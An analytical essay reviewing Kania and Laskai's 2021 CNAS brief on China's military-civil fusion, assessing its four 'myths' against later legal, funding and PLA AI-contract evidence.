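# Kania and Laskai on the Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion

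## What military-civil fusion is and what Kania and Laskai set out to correct

Military-civil fusion is China's drive to join its civilian economy to its defence industry. *Myths and Realities of China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, a policy brief by Elsa B. Kania and Lorand Laskai, mainly argues that the strategy was still more an ambition than an achievement in early 2021, although much of Washington spoke of it as an accomplished fact. The brief corrects four common American beliefs about the strategy. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published it on 28 January 2021, eight days after Joe Biden took office.

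Kania was then a doctoral candidate at Harvard who studied Chinese military innovation. Laskai was a law student at Yale and a visiting researcher at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and had earlier worked for the Financial Times in Beijing. In a summary of their argument for Defense One (2021) the next month, they called American concerns about military-civil fusion legitimate, because Chinese companies had several times acquired sensitive technology and quietly passed it to the military. But they disputed the view that military-civil fusion was already a fully developed system.

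The strategy aims to remove the barriers between the civilian economy and the defence sector, so that each can use the other's technology, talent and facilities. Those barriers are high. A few large state-owned enterprises dominate Chinese arms production, and Kania and Laskai describe them as slow, attached to their monopolies and remote from the commercial companies that produce most new technology. A private firm that wanted to sell to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, needed licences that could cost up to a million renminbi (about $141,000) and take years to obtain, and it could usually make more money elsewhere.

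"Spin-on" brings civilian technology into the military, and "spin-off" turns military technology to civilian use. American concern is almost entirely about spin-on, and much of it is about dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. But fusion covers much more than weapons research. Kania's 2019 article for The Strategy Bridge, *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*, mentions e-commerce companies that supply the PLA Air Force with delivery drones, and shipping companies that joined sea-crossing drills that would obviously be useful for a landing on Taiwan.

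### From Deng's integration to Xi's fusion

Deng Xiaoping, who led China's economic reforms from 1978, called for *junmin jiehe*. English texts usually translate this as civil-military integration, the general term for any country's sharing of assets between civilian and defence industry. At first, resources moved mostly from the military to the civilian economy, the opposite of the flow that worries Washington. Kania explains in The Strategy Bridge that Deng's priority was to rebuild a ruined civilian economy, and integration meant using military resources to do so.

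As China grew richer, the emphasis shifted towards the military, with modest results. Kania and Laskai write that through the 1990s and 2000s, private firms struggled to raise the capital or build the skills that defence work required, and the PLA kept buying from its usual suppliers. Corruption also played a part. Some commanders on the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, seem to have stayed with the state conglomerates even where a private company may have had the better product.

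The newer term, *junmin ronghe* or military-civil fusion, was in use before Xi Jinping came to power. In *Beyond Fusion*, Tobin, Goldman and Kurata (2024) write that Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, called for "Military-Civil Fusion with Chinese characteristics" in 2007, and that few people in the United States paid attention. *Jiehe* suggests combining two things, while *ronghe* suggests melting them together. Official translators kept using "civil-military integration" for both, which probably made the change harder for English readers to notice. In *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration*, Fritz finds the same shift towards "fusion" in China's Five-Year Plans and academic writing.

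Xi made fusion a national strategy in 2015. In January 2017 the party created a Central Commission for the Development of Military-Civil Fusion with Xi at its head. The provinces set up their own commissions, and that October the party wrote the strategy into its charter. That year's national AI plan also listed fusion among its "six main duties", as Laskai noted in an earlier Jamestown Foundation article, *Civil-Military Fusion and the PLA’s Pursuit of Dominance in Emerging Technologies*.

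This history refutes Myth 1, that fusion is a new initiative peculiar to Xi. If anything, the case is stronger than Kania and Laskai made it. They associate the new name with Xi, but Hu's speech came five years before Xi took over, and they note in their legal section that a "Military-Civil Fusion Promotion Law" was on the legislature's agenda in March 2012, months before the handover. A lexicon of the overlapping Chinese terms from Air University, the US Air Force's academic centre, attributes some version of the idea to every generation of party leaders. Xi added rank, organisation and money. Kania acknowledged this in a 2023 interview, The China Project's *The myths and realities of China’s Military-Civil Fusion program*, saying there was a degree of reality in this myth and in most of the others.

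### Attention as a sign of weakness

Kania and Laskai conclude from this history that the leadership's attention to military-civil fusion "reflects the current weaknesses and challenges, not the strength, of the Chinese system". They reason that leaders satisfied with their progress would not need to proclaim a national strategy, create a central commission and put Xi in charge of it. But they think it is too soon to write the effort off, because Xi's backing and the PLA's real interest in commercial technology might yet produce breakthroughs.

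Later evidence supports the diagnosis. In *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, Tang reads the defence chapters of China's plan for 2026 to 2030 in a similar way, reasoning that policies repeated in plan after plan have probably not worked. The PLA's newspaper warned in 2019 that fusion was slow or stalling in some regions, although private firms in theory had full access to military programmes. In 2025 officials were still adjusting the certification procedures. The new plan promises "green channels" to speed frontier civilian technology into military use, which Tang takes as a hint that the ordinary routes remain blocked. An analysis in War on the Rocks, a national security outlet, also finds that entrenched problems in the party-state hold back procurement reform and fusion, including a system that rewards political patronage over professional competence.

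However, all this concerns where things stood when the leaders acted. Attention from the top also brings money and staff, and makes it dangerous to stall. In the interview with The China Project, Kania said that the network of commissions, which reaches down to the local level, may be unwieldy but gives the effort a scale that could matter a great deal if China had to turn commercial industry to war production. In her testimony to a congressional commission that spring, *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (2023), she called fusion "a consequential component" of Beijing's strategy to overtake the United States. Lee (2025), in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, goes further and argues that fusion has already accelerated the PLA's modernization.

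Tang sees the new plan as a sign of resolve as well as failure. Beijing has issued binding regulations alongside it, and the recent purges of senior officers have shown that disobedience is punished. He adds that the PLA made large gains over the past decade despite its inefficiencies, so even partial reform could bring more. His examples of the regulations are less convincing on fusion, because they deal with military theory, fuel supplies, party discipline and litigation, and none obviously makes it easier for a private software company to win a contract.

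The inference that fusion reflects "weakness, not strength" is a fair reading of why Xi elevated it in 2015 and 2017. But it is a poor basis for predicting how fusion would turn out, because a programme that begins in frustration can still gain strength.

### Why Washington took it up

Before 2018, mainly specialists in Chinese military modernization studied fusion. By then the phrase was common in Chinese official documents, and American officials used it to name a grievance they already had, that Chinese entities were acquiring American know-how and that some of it ended up with the PLA. Ryan Martinson makes this point in *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2026 article for The Diplomat. The term caught on partly because alarm over Made in China 2025, Beijing's industrial plan for advanced manufacturing, was fresh, and because the technologies in question, including AI,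 came largely from commercial companies and universities with American partners.

Vice President Mike Pence raised military-civil fusion in October 2019 and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo did so in January 2020. The administration later cited it in support of measures ranging from excluding Huawei to refusing student visas. Kania and Laskai object that the term was by then no longer being used in its proper sense. The May 2020 proclamation on visas defined fusion as action "to acquire and divert foreign technologies". That definition describes technology transfer in general and omits the domestic reform that makes up most of the policy.

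Myth 1 mattered to this debate because anyone who takes fusion for a recent invention will not know how often it has disappointed its sponsors. The three other beliefs that Kania and Laskai set out to correct bear more directly on policy:

- Myth 2 is that fusion gives China a clear and perhaps decisive advantage over the United States in national defence.
- Myth 3 is that Chinese law obliges companies to take part.
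- Myth 4 is that nearly every Chinese enterprise already does take part, so that almost any collaboration with Chinese researchers will end up helping the PLA.

### What the brief rests on

The brief gives each of the four myths its own section, sets a "reality" against it, and closes with questions that Kania and Laskai could not answer. Its 107 endnotes cite mostly open sources, many in Chinese: Xi's speeches, the party charter, statutes, the PLA's newspaper, commentary from law firms and military researchers, and companies' own announcements. Kania and Laskai also use counts of private firms with weapons-production licences, Chinese experts' estimates of participation, and one author's own tally of investment funds.

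This is good evidence of what Chinese leaders want and what Chinese insiders complain about, but much weaker evidence of results. A speech by Xi establishes a goal. Another source is an article about obstacles by someone in a PLA Air Force equipment office. It may be a neutral report or a plea for a favourite reform, and an outsider can seldom tell which. Licence counts show how many suppliers are eligible to do certain kinds of work, but not whether they delivered anything or whether it was useful. The counts also miss suppliers that do not need that licence, as Kania and Laskai acknowledge. The company examples prove that cooperation happens, but not how often, and outsiders cannot see classified contracts at all.

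In discussing the big technology companies, Kania and Laskai distinguish a lack of evidence that a firm works with the military from confirmation that it does not. They also note that institutions with military ties were fairly easy to identify, "at least for the time being", because so many advertised their ties.

### Intelligentization, and a word that went quiet

That openness was already fading. China's defence white paper of July 2019 mentions fusion only in passing, in a section on one branch of the PLA. In it, the government also urges the armed forces to speed up "intelligentization" (*zhinenghua*), the PLA's term for building AI and related technologies into its forces and its way of fighting. In Chinese doctrine, this stage follows mechanization (roughly the age of engines and armour) and informatization (the age of networks and sensors). Fusion is one way to get the technology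 for intelligentization. That term does not appear in the brief, which covers AI through examples of companies, laboratories and contests.

Chinese leaders have since kept using "intelligentized" but moved away from *junmin ronghe*. In his 2022 guidance to the PLA, Xi called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligentized combat capabilities", according to *Back to the Future*, Cheung's (2025) study of China's militarization. The outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which Beijing released on 13 March 2026, adds the construction of an intelligentized military system. The phrase *junmin ronghe* does not appear in its defence chapters. Martinson finds no direct mention of the phrase anywhere in the outline, and dates Xi's last public use of it to about 2019.

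The outline still contains the substance of fusion. Tang treats Chapter 56 as the fusion chapter without further comment, and its provisions support that reading. Besides the green channels, it provides for common military and civilian standards, infrastructure that meets defence requirements, and shared planning and resources. Even the word *ronghe* still appears in one sentence, which calls for "new quality productive forces", the party's phrase for advanced industry, to fuse efficiently with new kinds of combat power. The chapter's title, however, uses the phrase "integrated national strategic system and capabilities".

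Martinson calls this concealment. The party charter still included fusion after its 2022 revision, and provincial fusion commissions were still at work last year. Guangdong's plan for 2021 to 2025 barely mentions fusion, but an appendix lists a forthcoming provincial plan for its "deep development", which was never made public. In Qingdao, a joint laboratory with the navy's submarine academy dropped "military-civil fusion" from its name and kept operating.

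Cheung's reading is compatible with this one. He sees the integrated national system as a bigger and broader undertaking than fusion, though the same central commission appears to run both. Xi used nearly the same words as the newer label in his report to the party congress of October 2017, before most of the American outcry, so the label cannot have begun as a cover story, even if it later became a convenient one.

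Chinese leaders' public silence about military-civil fusion is a problem for the argument that promoting the policy is a sign of its weakness. If frequent promotion meant that fusion was failing, silence should mean that it had succeeded, and nobody interprets the last seven years that way. How often Chinese leaders mention the policy in public seems to depend at least as much on the foreign audience as on how well the policy is working.

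## Whether state power gives China an advantage over the United States

The belief that fusion gives China a decisive military advantage (Myth 2) leans heavily on the belief that Chinese companies have no choice about joining in (Myth 3). Written out as one argument, the two beliefs go like this:

1. Chinese law obliges companies to share their technology with the PLA.
2. Where the law does not, the party-state can compel them anyway.
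3. Compulsion and state money together fuse the civilian and defence economies.
4. So China holds a decisive advantage over the United States, where the government mostly has to persuade companies.

Kania and Laskai answer each step of the argument, though they do not lay it out this way. They show that the legal claim is wrong. The claim about compulsion is largely right, and most of the serious disagreement with them is about how much follows from it.

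### What Chinese law requires

In August 2019 the investor Peter Thiel wrote in the New York Times that a recent amendment to China's constitution required all research done in the country to be shared with the PLA. In October 2019 Pence said that companies in China, including foreign ones, must share their technologies with the military "by law and presidential fiat". In January 2020 Pompeo told a Silicon Valley audience that Chinese companies and researchers must do so "under penalty of law".

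Kania and Laskai trace Thiel's claim to the October 2017 revision of the Communist Party's constitution, which binds only party members. The state constitution, which at least on paper binds everyone, contains no such requirement. Even the party's constitution only lists fusion as the last of seven strategies that officials are supposed to carry out, in a sentence that also includes reviving the countryside and sustainable development and does not order anyone to share anything.

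Other commentators have relied on China's general security laws, which are a better basis for the claim. Article 9 of the 1997 National Defence Law provides for rewards for contributing to national defence and legal consequences for anyone who "refuses to perform national defense obligations". Article 11 of the 2015 National Security Law gives citizens and enterprises a duty to safeguard national security, which the party takes to include economic and technological security. Kania and Laskai concede that a determined official could stretch either article to cover a company's research, but they object that neither mentions handing over technology and that the 1997 law had done very little to bring civilian firms into military work.

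Kania and Laskai's legal section quotes the 1997 defence law, but a revised version had come into force on 1 January 2021, four weeks before they published. JURIST's *China amended national defense law takes effect* (2021) counts 54 revised articles, six new ones and three deletions. According to NPC Observer's *NPCSC Passes New Criminal Law Amendment, Revises National Defense Law* (2020), the revision mostly wrote existing military policy into law.

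The changes that could matter to companies concern emergencies. Chan reported in *China’s military takes charge of war powers with new defence law* that the revision weakened the State Council, China's cabinet, and gave the Central Military Commission authority to mobilize civilian resources. Article 47, in China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), provides for national or local mobilization when the country's sovereignty, territory or "development interests" are threatened. The last term is broad enough that a government could plausibly apply it to a foreign technology embargo. The Jamestown Foundation's *China’s Updated National Defense Law* treats the revision as partly symbolic and partly a consolidation of Xi's mobilization powers. None of these accounts describes a peacetime duty to give the PLA technology, so omitting these changes does not undermine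 Kania and Laskai's conclusion, but it makes the state's reserve powers look smaller than they are.

China's legislature had a draft law on military-civil fusion by the autumn of 2018 but then made little progress with it. China would hardly have needed such a law if a general duty already existed. Kania and Laskai report that Chinese specialists saw the lack of a law as an obstacle. PLA regulations do not bind people outside the PLA's authority, and nobody had settled how to protect intellectual property or how technology should pass between defence and commercial firms. Much of what the law was meant to settle would probably have reassured companies, which is nearly the opposite of what Pompeo described.

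China still appears to have no military-civil fusion law. NPC Observer (2023) lists the Military-Civil Fusion Development Law among seven unfinished projects that the legislature dropped from its five-year plan in September 2023. It suggests that the leadership may have wanted to avoid foreign attention and to deal with fusion through other statutes, such as a planned space law. But it also notes that the plan, which runs to 2028, is not binding and leaves room for unlisted bills on defence. A separate defence industry law has also moved slowly. The industry's regulator began drafting it in 2015, and Changhao (2025) reported in February 2025 that a legislative committee was still asking the drafters to speed up.

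None of this disposes of Pence's "presidential fiat", because a fiat does not need a statute.

### What compulsion can deliver

Kania and Laskai concede that if the Chinese military or government badly wants a technology that a company holds, it can get it by pressure outside the law. The company has far less chance than an American one of resisting in court or in the press, as Apple did when the FBI wanted it to unlock an iPhone.

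Kania and Laskai doubt that state power can create an integrated defence economy. A modern weapon has tens of thousands of components from many suppliers, and the American F-35 fighter has nearly 1,900 suppliers. Officials can seize a particular invention, but it is much harder to threaten 1,900 firms into improving their parts year after year. A firm under threat also has no reason to volunteer an idea that officials did not know to ask for.

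Kania and Laskai also give examples of companies that resisted. When the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi stalled and then handed over paper printouts, which were much harder to use than digital files. Alibaba and Tencent initially refused to give the central bank customers' loan data for a credit-scoring programme. Research on Chinese corporate governance suggests that even state-owned enterprises often comply with party orders only symbolically.

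These examples are weak evidence about the PLA. In both cases a civilian regulator wanted consumer data that was commercially valuable to the company, and the companies' resistance may have been temporary. Defiance also looks expensive, since the same regulator fined Didi about 8 billion yuan (roughly $1.2 billion) for data violations in July 2022. Kania and Laskai warn against taking the examples as proof that the companies are autonomous. The examples do show that companies can delay and sabotage a state order even when they cannot refuse it.

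Emily Weinstein, an analyst at CSET, replied to this argument in Foreign Policy in 2021. She cited a Reuters report that BGI, the world's largest genomics company, was working with the Chinese military and had probably given it access to foreign genetic data. She also cited a former senior CIA official's statement that Tencent does not take daily direction from China's security services, but provides help whenever they need it. In her view, what the Chinese military can already obtain is what matters, regardless of how far China is from its own goal. She warned that if an incomplete strategy produces this, a successful one "could be catastrophic".

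Weinstein is right about the standard for judging fusion. Xi wants a nearly seamless system, and fusion could fall short of that for decades while still giving the PLA a great deal. But neither the complaints of Chinese insiders, on which the brief relies, nor Weinstein's two cases show how much technology is being transferred. One of her cases is a probable transfer of data, and the other is a former official's general description of a relationship with the intelligence services.

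Weinstein also called the comparison between Chinese fusion and American defence innovation a "false equivalency". Kania and Laskai make the comparison quite forcefully, and they warn that Americans who condemn fusion invite charges of hypocrisy. But they also identify a basic difference. American firms can work with the government under the rule of law and public accountability, without much fear that officials will intrude or that a state-owned rival will steal their technology. Weinstein argues that the party-state's hold over companies makes fusion more threatening, while Kania and Laskai argue that it makes fusion less productive.

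Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies China's technology sector, supported the second view in a reply to Weinstein. He argued that compulsion destroys the trust that integration depends on, because a company that expects the army to take whatever it reveals will reveal less or avoid militarily useful fields.

Both sides can be right, because they have different kinds of transfer in mind. Genetic data, source code or a trained AI model can be copied in an afternoon, so Weinstein's worry is more pressing for those. A jet engine programme needs willing suppliers for twenty years, and so does military software that engineers have to keep adapting to new sensors and new enemies. A single seizure of an AI system might therefore give the PLA something valuable that it could not keep up to date.

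### What state money buys

China can also pay companies to take part. Since 2015, state and commercial investors have set up more than 35 funds for firms involved in fusion. Their announced totals add up to $68.5 billion, according to the CNAS brief. By comparison, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the US military, had a budget of $44 million in 2019.

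Kania and Laskai call this comparison misleading. Most Chinese government funds have to raise about two-thirds of their money from outside investors, and officials often announce the total they hope to raise. Some funds do not spend everything they raise, and Chinese accounts mention "turmoil and greed" in the management of others. An unknown share of the money may go back to the state-owned arms companies whose dominance fusion is supposed to reduce.

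A rough calculation shows how much these doubts could matter. Spread over four years, the announced total is about $17 billion a year. If the funds raise only a quarter of that, they would have about $4.3 billion a year. If they spend only a quarter of what they raise, their spending would be about $1.1 billion, and if only a quarter of that reaches firms outside the state-owned arms industry, those firms would receive about $0.27 billion. The US government's small-business research programme, which pays small firms to develop new technology, spends about $4 billion a year.

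These discounts are assumptions, and applying three in a row magnifies any mistake. If each discount left half of the money, the result would be about $2.1 billion, eight times the $0.27 billion estimate. China would still be behind the American programme, which it would match only if each discount left around 62 percent. The ranking is therefore much more reliable than the dollar estimate.

The comparison also depends on which American programme is used. The small-business programme serves civilian agencies as well, so part of the $4 billion has little to do with defence. Even after all three cuts, the Chinese funds would have about six times the Defense Innovation Unit's 2019 budget. The doubts about the funds are a good reason to stop quoting $68.5 billion as if China had spent it, but these comparisons don't show which country spends more on bringing civilian technology into its armed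 forces.

More money would not necessarily remove the main obstacle either. Kania and Laskai write that Xi has essentially given up on reforming the large state-owned enterprises, apart from letting private investors buy into some of them, a change they consider cosmetic. Local governments have opened industrial parks and fusion zones across the country, including a cluster for AI and high-performance computing in Tianjin, but results vary widely. Kania and Laskai find real progress in drones, robotics, launch vehicles and small satellites.

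Other specialists were no more impressed in the roundtable by Bitzinger, Evron and Yang (2021), *China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, published in the same month as the brief. Evron finds that fusion had not significantly improved how the PLA buys equipment. He expects its most immediate contribution to be foreign know-how for high-priority weapons, the one part of fusion that Washington was already watching. Yang adds an obstacle that state power makes worse. China's secrecy rules have deterred civilian firms that might otherwise have taken part, and those rules have tightened under Xi.

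Four years later Cheung described national strategic integration, the broader policy that now seems to include fusion, as opaque and "still in its infancy". Compulsion and money have clearly moved some technology between the civilian and military economies, but nobody has shown that they have fused the two.

### How the two countries compare

Kania and Laskai report that Chinese scholars also use the phrase "military-civil fusion" for the American system, and generally think the United States has achieved more of it than any other country. Chinese state media often repeat the claim that 85 percent of the US military's core technology comes from the private sector. Chinese agencies have also copied American institutions. They run prize contests in the style of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the Central Military Commission set up a "rapid-response small group" in Shenzhen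 with much the same job as the Defense Innovation Unit.

Chinese reports describe the Pentagon and Silicon Valley as "hand in hand," while American officials complain about the gap between them. Chinese admiration does not show how well the American system works. Chinese reformers have an interest in a flattering picture of the United States, just as American officials who want more money for innovation have an interest in an alarming picture of China.

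The American successes that Kania and Laskai list (the integrated circuit, GPS, the internet and stealth) are also hard to compare with fusion. All but the integrated circuit began as defence projects, so they mainly show how well the US government can fund research and let others use the results. Fusion is supposed to work in the opposite direction, by helping the PLA absorb what commercial firms have already invented.

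Ding's 2025 paper compares the two countries directly instead of relying on such examples. He divides integration into four channels through which civilian and defence industry can share resources: research, technology and know-how, facilities, and finance. He then looks for indicators that exist for both countries. One is the average number of civilian patents that a defence patent cites, because he reasons that defence engineers who draw on civilian work will cite it. He also compares how far defence contracts are open to competitive bidding and how the defence industry recruits graduates. Overall, he finds that the American defence industry is more integrated with civilian industry than China's is.

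Ding's comparison of patent citations is the best evidence against the idea that China is already ahead, and its major strength is applying the same test to both countries. But patent citations depend partly on legal practice. American applicants must disclose the relevant earlier inventions they know of, which tends to lengthen their citation lists. Unless the count allows for that, part of any gap between the two countries may have nothing to do with defence. The measure also covers the whole defence industry, from ammunition to satellites, so it cannot isolate AI, and PLA procurement records are a more direct guide there.

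Averages can also hide the sectors that matter most. In his essay for the roundtable, Bitzinger writes that as late as the mid-1990s China's commercial shipbuilding had done little for its navy, because the skills needed for simple cargo ships were no use for modern warships. The yards then moved on to more sophisticated vessels, building huge dry docks, buying computerized cutting and welding tools, more than doubling their capacity and learning advanced design from Japanese, South Korean and German partners. Because Chinese yards usually build warships alongside commercial vessels, the navy benefited too, and its new ships improved in quality and grew in number. The PLA also benefited from the growth of China's commercial electronics industry, whose products it could buy off the shelf.

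Shipbuilding is a problem for both sides of the argument. It undercuts the idea that China needed to compel private innovators, since the gains came largely from shared facilities and foreign partnerships. It also suggests that Kania and Laskai put too much weight on how many private firms take part, because big state-owned yards could combine civilian and military work themselves. Anyone who had measured the sector in 1995 would have dismissed its prospects. In aircraft manufacturing, by contrast, Bitzinger finds that Chinese firms still built civilian and military planes in separate facilities with little apparent contact between them, and that the two kinds of aircraft share much less technology.

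Bitzinger considers Xi's programme far more ambitious than the earlier ones and thinks it could eventually produce a military that worries the United States and its allies. He also calls it a gamble, with no certainty that it will work better than previous attempts. His tone is more alarmed than Kania and Laskai's, but he is forecasting what might happen if fusion succeeds, which does not support the claim that China already has a decisive advantage.

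Kania had come somewhat closer to his view by April 2023. She told the congressional commission that fusion was unlikely ever to achieve the seamless integration the party wants but was "nonetheless a critical enabler", with perhaps its greatest effect in newer fields such as space, robotics and AI.

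## How much commercial AI reaches the Chinese military

Kania's expectation that fusion would matter most in fields such as AI depends on how many civilian companies and researchers work with the PLA. Myth 4 is that nearly all of them do, and that almost any collaboration with China therefore helps its armed forces. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, then the most senior American military officer, warned that Google's work in China brought a "direct benefit" to the Chinese military.

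The CNAS brief cites a 2019 estimate by Chinese experts that only 2 percent of the country's private high-tech firms did defence work, mostly in supporting roles. Chinese scholars had put the share at under 1 percent in 2010. If the two estimates are comparable, participation at least doubled in nine years but remained low.

Licence figures show a similar pattern, though the trend depends on which licence is counted. At the start of 2016, about 1,000 private firms held the licence for researching and producing advanced weapons, only 300 more than in 2010. Not every supplier needs that licence, and in 2018 about 2,300 private firms held a separate permit for making military equipment. The number obtaining that permit had risen 360 percent since 2012. Some firms almost certainly hold both, so adding the two figures would count those firms twice.

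Cost and delay deterred some firms. Companies with foreign investors, including investors from Hong Kong and Macau, also could not get the necessary licences, which ruled out many of China's leading technology companies unless officials made an exception. The cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 left the New York Stock Exchange and relisted in China, apparently to show its loyalty and qualify for sensitive government work.

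All these figures are about companies, but Myth 4 is also about research collaboration, so the 2 percent estimate can't be used to judge the risk of working with a Chinese university. Kania and Laskai write that several hundred Chinese universities take military money, teach military students, do defence research or run programmes for it. They include Tsinghua University, which does classified military research, and the Seven Sons of National Defence, seven universities with long and close ties to the defence industry.

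### Three AI partnerships

The brief's AI examples involve some of China's best-known companies. In January 2018 the search company Baidu and an institute of CETC, a state-owned defence electronics group, announced a joint laboratory for "intelligent command and control". Command and control is how commanders direct their forces, so the military purpose is plain. But the announcement establishes only that the two organisations meant to work together, and Kania and Laskai do not identify any system that the laboratory produced.

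Baidu and the speech-recognition company iFlytek also helped to organise a contest in machine reading. The equipment department of the Central Military Commission directed the contest and wanted to apply the techniques to military intelligence. A contest like this lets the PLA see what civilian teams can do and lets the teams learn what the PLA wants, but it does not mean that the PLA bought anyone's software.

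Tianjin's local government set up an AI fusion centre associated with the National Supercomputing Center. The centre works with the PLA's Academy of Military Science and has a partnership with SubBlue, which makes undersea robots for military and civilian customers. This arrangement is more durable than a contest because it gives civilian firms ongoing access to military researchers. In her 2023 testimony, Kania still found the results of such partnerships hard to evaluate.

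In the brief, Kania and Laskai had treated low participation mainly as a sign that fusion was unfinished. In her later testimony, Kania repeated the estimates of 2 percent, 1,000 licences and 2,300 permits, but argued that the number of firms might not matter much, because "a small number of impactful contributors can have disproportionate influence". She also thought that participation had grown since, although she called her evidence anecdotal and incomplete.

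She went further on the comparison with the United States, judging that the scope and scale of Chinese fusion was "probably on track to exceed" similar American efforts. This claim is about the size of the effort, so it is compatible with Ding's finding that the American defence industry is better integrated with civilian industry. She still thought that coercion was unlikely to work as a general system, and that only a fairly small share of private companies had taken part.

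### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

If a few suppliers can matter a great deal, knowing who they are is more useful than knowing how many firms hold a licence. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) provides the best public evidence on who the AI suppliers are. The three CSET researchers collected 2,857 notices from 2023 and 2024 announcing the winners of AI-related contracts. The buyer was the PLA in most cases and a state-owned arms company in a few.

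Their broad definition of "AI-related" covers drones, simulators, data labelling and hardware that might run AI, as well as AI software. Most of the 12 contracts with the drone maker JOUAV, for example, were for drones and related technology.

The notices name 1,560 winners. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 that had won at least two contracts and sorted them into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", which are companies that do not themselves report state ownership. Nontraditional vendors made up 243 of the 338.

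| Repeat winners, 2023–24 | Contracts | Known value | Share of known value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 764 | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,048 |
| State-owned enterprises | about 410 | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 423 | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,438 |

The shares, and the number of contracts for state-owned enterprises, are calculated from CSET's totals and averages. Nontraditional vendors won the most contracts of any group, just under half of those in the table, but received only about a quarter of the money.

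Some notices do not give a price. If each missing price is set at the average for that type of supplier, nontraditional vendors' share of the money is still about 26 percent. The bigger uncertainty comes from the firms and institutions that won only one contract, which CSET did not classify. They account for about $148 million of the $535.5 million in known contract value. Depending on how many of them are nontraditional vendors, the share could be from 19 to 47 percent.

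Eleven of the top 15 contract winners were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. CETC, Baidu's partner in the laboratory, won 90 contracts, more than any other state-owned enterprise. Award notices may understate how much commercial technology the PLA buys, because a private firm's software counts as a state-owned enterprise's sale if the PLA buys it as part of that enterprise's system.

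The label "nontraditional vendor" can mislead in the other direction. iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts, the most of any such vendor, including one for speech processing and translation and another for decision support. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares. The US government had put iFlytek on a trade blacklist two years earlier. iFlytek executives were the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership group. iFlytek had helped run the machine-reading contest, so in this case a visible sign of interest did come before sales by a closely connected company. It is unknown whether the contest had anything to do with the sales.

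Sichuan Tengden, which won six contracts, is the most impressive case. It sold the PLA Rocket Force the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone that has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues describe this as one of the first known times a company outside the state-owned sector supplied the PLA with a complete military system.

Tengden's founder had been deputy director of a state-owned aircraft design institute, where he helped design the J-10 fighter, and two regional governments invested heavily in the company. It looks more like a defence engineer's start-up with state backing than a commercial technology firm that moved into military work because of military-civil fusion.

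Universities without prominent military links also won contracts. An Australian Strategic Policy Institute database rates Chinese universities by the risk that their work helps the military. It rated 29 of the 51 universities with at least two AI contracts as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low. It did not list the other eight. East China Normal University, rated low, won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings.

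This weakens the brief's reassurance that institutions with military ties were fairly easy to identify. For 22 of these 51 universities, a foreign partner who checked the standard database would have found at most a moderate warning.

### What the contract data can support

The notices are an unrepresentative sample of Chinese military buying. They exclude classified purchases, and their total value is tiny compared with a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. Vendors report their own ownership, and McFaul and colleagues think many of the nontraditional vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

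Nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts they bid for, and state-owned enterprises won 63 percent of theirs. CSET says this challenges the idea that state-owned enterprises face little competition, but acknowledges that each notice lists only the three best bids. The evidence is weaker still because the comparison covers only suppliers that won at least twice, which leaves out every vendor that bid repeatedly and won nothing. Fewer than half of the 3,789 organisations that bid won a contract.

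The figures also do not prove that fusion policy worked. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, and 73 of them between 2015 and 2017, while Xi was promoting fusion. But the number of Chinese technology companies was growing rapidly anyway. Two years of notices cannot separate the policy's effect from that of this wider growth, and McFaul and colleagues do not claim to do so.

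These findings are consistent with the 2 percent estimate, which is a share of all private high-tech firms, while the CSET figures are shares of AI contracts. As a hypothetical example, if China had 100,000 private high-tech firms and 2 percent did defence work, those 2,000 firms could easily include all 243 nontraditional vendors. The 243 vendors could then win every AI contract that the PLA announces, even though the other 98,000 firms did no defence work.

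So Myth 4 can be false even if commercial suppliers matter a good deal to military AI, much as Kania suggested in 2023. The figures also come from different years, and the older one covers every kind of defence work. Neither measures what share of China's AI companies sell to the PLA, which is probably what a foreign investor or research partner most wants to know.

### From a downloadable model to a working system

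A statement that the PLA "uses" a commercial AI model can mean four quite different things:

- **Availability:** anyone, including an army, can obtain the model.
- **A tender:** a military unit has asked suppliers for a product that uses it.
- **A contract:** a supplier has won the job of providing that product.
- **A fielded capability:** military personnel are using the finished product in their operations.

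The Chinese military can obtain commercial AI with very little cooperation from the companies that make it. Kania and Laskai noted in 2021 that military users have access to the AI tools that Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek share openly, as well as to those shared by American institutions. This matters more now that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, have spread. A contractor can install Alibaba's Qwen on a military network even if Alibaba has no agreement with the PLA. The bar on foreign investors then matters much less, because the model's developer does not have to be the supplier.

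American companies use Chinese models in the same way. Airbnb told congressional investigators that it runs customised versions of Qwen on infrastructure in the United States and has never paid a Chinese model developer. IANS, an Indian news agency, reports this in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), its account of a congressional report.

Chinese military researchers have also used closed American models. A Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, carried by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that researchers had trained Chinese defence systems on the outputs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This doesn't require a Chinese company to cooperate, so it could continue even if fusion failed completely. However, papers and patents are evidence of research, and the systems they describe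 may never reach a military unit.

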